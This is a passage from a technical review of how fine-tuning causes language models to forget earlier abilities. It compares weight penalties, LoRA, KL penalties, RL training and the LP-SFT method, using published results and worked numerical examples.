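(pₜ − 1)h if t is the correct token, and pₜh otherwise

Suppose a model pretrained on English is trained on Korean text. Many English tokens are never correct there, so every step pushes their scores down a little. The gradients are tiny but consistent in direction. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so the update is about ηg/(|g| + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. With a gradient of 10⁻⁷ and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the token's weights move by 91% of a full step. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ reduces that to 0.1%.

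Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, tested this by freezing one group of weights at a time during training on Korean. They measured forgetting as the rise in prediction loss on English text and code. In five of six settings, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing what the model learned. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed at most 12%. The sixth setting used the smallest model, which was unstable at its normal learning rate. Raising ε for the output layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights.

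Where forgetting occurs in a model depends on the new data. When models were trained on English instructions, whose vocabulary they already used, freezing the output layer prevented under 3% of the forgetting in two models and about 12% in a third. Freezing the feed-forward layers prevented 28% to 45% of the forgetting but also reduced learning by 4% to 15%.

A feature penalty like LDIFS does not act on the output layer, so it would not limit drift in that layer's weights. L2-SP could limit this drift by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights, which a generative model's output layer already has.

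### Weight penalties

The only change the L2-SP penalty needs for language models is dropping the separate term for a new head. Direct evidence on it is limited, though. The Qwen, Llama and FLOW experiments described earlier may have used penalties too weak to prevent much forgetting, so they show little about how a strong penalty would perform.

Researchers also use variants. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning (2025)* uses an L1 penalty towards the pretrained weights as one of its baselines, and *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning? (2025)* constrains weights more strongly the more they matter for general abilities.

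The most informative comparison comes from a related setting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five reasoning tasks in a row. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After each task, their method finds the weights that changed most and adds them to a protected set, which takes less computation than the Fisher weighting it replaces. During later tasks, it penalises moving the protected weights away from their values at the end of the previous task.

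| Penalty | Mean accuracy just after learning each task | Mean accuracy after all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| L1, random weights | 69.2 | 56.2 |
| L2, weights that moved most | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| L1, weights that moved most | 69.7 | 67.3 |

The L1 penalty prevented most of the forgetting, while the L2 penalty prevented very little. In the 2018 image experiments, by contrast, L1-SP did poorly. Luo and colleagues argue that L2 lets many small changes accumulate. Penalty strength may also matter, because if a weight moves by 0.001, the squared penalty is a thousandth of the absolute penalty at the same λ.

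The anchor is the previous task's model, not the base model, and the first task has no penalty. Even so, the L1 version averaged 64.3% on eleven outside benchmarks, compared with 59.5% for the base model and 50.9% without the penalty. But on one of them, RealWorldQA, the score fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

A low learning rate can partly replace an anchor to the pretrained model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining (2026)* reports that low fine-tuning rates implicitly preserve a base model's features and capabilities. But Chen and colleagues found that although a smaller rate reduced forgetting in supervised training, it also left target accuracy lower, even after more epochs.

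### LoRA limits the form of the change

LoRA adds a low-rank correction BA to a pretrained weight matrix W₀, giving W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training only B and A adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have but not how large it can be, since multiplying B by 100 makes the change 100 times larger at the same rank.

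*Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* cites *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that LoRA can reduce forgetting in transformers. Later results show that this protection is conditional. In *LP-SFT*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B on general instructions with rank-64 LoRA, and its average over nine measures of maths, code and general knowledge fell from 63.5 to 54.0. With the same adapters and a different loss, the average was 63.8, so the change of loss protected the model, rather than the limit on rank.

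Han and colleagues found that forgetting under LoRA grew 16-fold in one model and 23-fold in another when they also made the output layer fully trainable. Anyone who relies on LoRA to limit forgetting should therefore check which layers remain fully trainable.

### The KL penalty

The counterpart of output matching in vision is a penalty on changes in the next-token probabilities. Li and Hoiem's version needed a fixed list of old classes, and a language model's vocabulary provides one. If π₀ and π are the base model's and the new model's probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at one position is

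KL(π₀‖π) = Σᵥ π₀(v) ln[π₀(v)/π(v)]

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Supervised fine-tuning with this penalty minimises

−ln π(y) + λ KL(π₀‖π)

at each position, where y is the correct token. RL usually uses the opposite direction and maximises

average reward − λ KL(π‖π₀)

The two directions can give very different values. Take a vocabulary of three tokens in which A is correct:

| Model | A | B | C | KL(π₀‖π) | KL(π‖π₀) |
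|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, alternatives kept | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuned, C nearly lost | 0.90 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

KL(π₀‖π) more than doubles when C nearly disappears, because the base model gave C a meaningful probability. KL(π‖π₀) hardly changes, because the new model almost never produces C. With λ = 1, the supervised loss is 0.51 for the base model, 0.42 for the second row and 0.88 for the third, so in the third row losing C raises the loss more than the gain on A lowers it.

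The penalty also limits the intended learning. In this example, with λ = 1, the total loss is lowest when A has a probability of 0.8. With λ = 0.05, it is lowest at 0.98.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why RL tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Their study included the small-network experiment in which KL(π₀‖π) on the new task predicted forgetting far better than weight distance did. They also trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, and used no KL penalty in RL. As RL improved accuracy on the new task, accuracy on older benchmarks stayed nearly constant. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on those benchmarks fell a lot, most sharply when the new task was maths.

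Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation starts from tasks with many correct answers. In the small-network task, the input is a handwritten digit and any label with the right parity counts as correct. Suppose that, for an even digit, the base model gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.3 and odd labels the remaining 0.2. The fully correct distribution nearest to the base model rescales the even labels to 0.625 and 0.375, with KL(π‖π₀) = 0.22. Supervised training in which the label is always "8" leads to a KL of 1.20. RL reinforces correct answers that the model already produces, so it tends towards the nearer solution. They prove this for a simplified case with a reward of 0 or 1.

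They also tested the explanation by changing the labels used in supervised training. When they chose labels that minimized the KL distance, supervised training caused less forgetting than RL did. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. These results are stronger evidence than the correlation because the labels changed while the training method stayed the same.

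In the language-model experiments, KL distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a weaker link across Llama and Qwen models, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. In one comparison, using Llama 3.2 1B, the relationship reversed. RL on an arithmetic game gave a KL distance of 70.6 and no forgetting, while supervised training on instructions gave a smaller distance of 61.1 and a loss of 26.2 points. KL distance may therefore be more useful for comparing training runs on one task than for comparing different tasks.

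Both groups attribute RL's advantage mainly to training on the model's own current answers. Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting in RL with and without a KL penalty (λ = 0.05), except when they trained Llama models on instructions. They also found that supervised training caused little forgetting if the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch. So a KL penalty seems to add little when the training data already keep the model close to its starting point.

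RL does not always keep a model close enough to its pretrained state to preserve its other abilities. In *CFA (2026)*, Qwen3-VL-4B reached 93.4% accuracy on a navigation task after RL and lost about 1 point on its worst-affected other benchmark. The same model lost 25 to 39 points on its worst benchmark after RL on medical questions or puzzles. After RL on navigation, a smaller version lost 40.5 points on its worst benchmark and a larger one lost 15 to 23, so model size does not predict the loss.

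Luo and colleagues explain such failures by where training measures the KL distance. The usual penalty uses prompts from the new task, but forgetting depends on behaviour on old ones. They prove that

loss of reward on an old task ≤ B √(H·KL_old/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H the maximum answer length in tokens and KL_old the average KL distance per token on the old task. The guarantee is loose for long answers. With B = 1, H = 1,000 and a KL distance of only 0.0001 per token, it still allows a loss of 0.22.

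In Luo and colleagues' five-task sequence, adding the usual KL penalty to one RL method raised the 4B model's final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%, but they found no consistent gain across model sizes. The KL penalty has a similar problem to LDIFS, whose penalty is computed only on the fine-tuning images. Measuring KL_old directly would require old prompts, so Luo and colleagues penalise weight movement instead.

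### LP-SFT

In LP-SFT, LP stands for local preservation, not linear probing. Wang and colleagues designed it to stop supervised fine-tuning from eliminating plausible alternatives to the training token. At each position, the method works as follows:

1. Take the ten tokens that the base model considers most likely, and remove the correct one if it is among them.
2. Rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, separately for the base model and the model in training.
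3. Add the KL divergence between the two rescaled distributions to the ordinary loss, with a weight of 1.

In the three-token example, removing A leaves the base model with probabilities of 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. The fine-tuned model that kept its alternatives has 0.80 and 0.20, and its penalty is 0.007. The one that nearly lost C has a penalty of 1.17. Unlike the full KL penalty, this one does not increase no matter how far training raises A, as long as B and C keep their relative sizes.

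Because the training text and the base model are fixed, one pass before training can store the ten tokens and their scores. For the 72B model, this pass took 25 GPU-hours, and training then took 120, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. ASFT, another method, which uses a full KL penalty, took 238 GPU-hours because it runs the base model throughout training. In a smaller test, extending LP-SFT's penalty from ten tokens to the whole vocabulary raised the average score by only 0.2 points.

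After Qwen3-14B trained on a mixture of maths, code and general instructions, its average over the nine measures was 65.3 with LP-SFT, 60.3 with ASFT and 58.6 with ordinary fine-tuning. The base model scored 66.8, so in this experiment LP-SFT mostly avoided harm from training that brought no overall benefit. Training on maths alone gives a clearer view of the trade-off. Here MATH-500, a set of competition problems, measures target accuracy, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, measures forgetting:

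| Model | MATH-500, base | Ordinary | LP-SFT | MMLU, base | Ordinary | LP-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 73.0 | 71.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 69.5 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 31.7 | 25.4 | 65.3 | 60.6 | 62.5 |

LP-SFT reduced forgetting in all three models. It also improved target accuracy for the two Qwen models but lowered it by 6 points for Llama. Llama was by far the weakest of the three at maths, so its base predictions were a poorer guide to which alternatives to protect. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and it matches the vision results, where anchoring did the most harm when the pretrained features suited the task poorly.

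The evidence for the mechanism is good. The comparison covers alternatives to which the base model gave a probability of at least 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning pushed 3.7% to 13.3% of them below 0.1%, depending on the model, compared with 0.8% to 1.8% for LP-SFT. The ranking of methods is less certain, because the runs used one random seed and ASFT was tested at only one penalty strength, 0.05.

### Hidden states and readable knowledge

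The language-model counterpart of LDIFS would penalise changes in the network's internal activations, or hidden states. None of the language-model experiments above tests such a penalty, so they can't show whether LDIFS's advantage over L2-SP carries over. The nearest evidence is from the small network of Shenfeld and colleagues, where the size of the change in activations explained 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, slightly less than Fisher-weighted weight distance did. This correlation, like the one for weight distance, does not show how well a penalty would work.

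There is more direct evidence that pretrained hidden states shape what fine-tuning learns. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) built new facts from ones a model may already know, such as which continent each place is in. They assigned every continent an arbitrary animal, such as "crab" for Europe, and fine-tuned all the model's weights on sentences linking some places to their animals, without mentioning continents. They then tested whether a model that learned to answer "crab" for Paris would give the same answer for Munich, which was not in the training data.

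Before fine-tuning, they trained a linear probe to read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's hidden state for each place. They did this for 70 relations in eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Within each model, relations that the probe read better also generalised better, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after accounting for how well the model could state the original facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers.

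Being able to state a fact correlated less strongly with generalisation, at 0.63 to 0.74, or 0.40 to 0.58 after accounting for the probe's accuracy. The fine-tuned models' mistakes also resembled the probe's. Of the models' wrong answers, 21.5% were among the probe's three highest-ranked answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects.

This result supports using a linear probe before fine-tuning to judge whether a model's features suit a task, as with image networks. The probe predicts target accuracy on new examples of the same relation. Mehri and Schütze did not measure forgetting or shifted accuracy, or change how readable the knowledge was, so their study does not show that preserving readable features during fine-tuning would improve the result.
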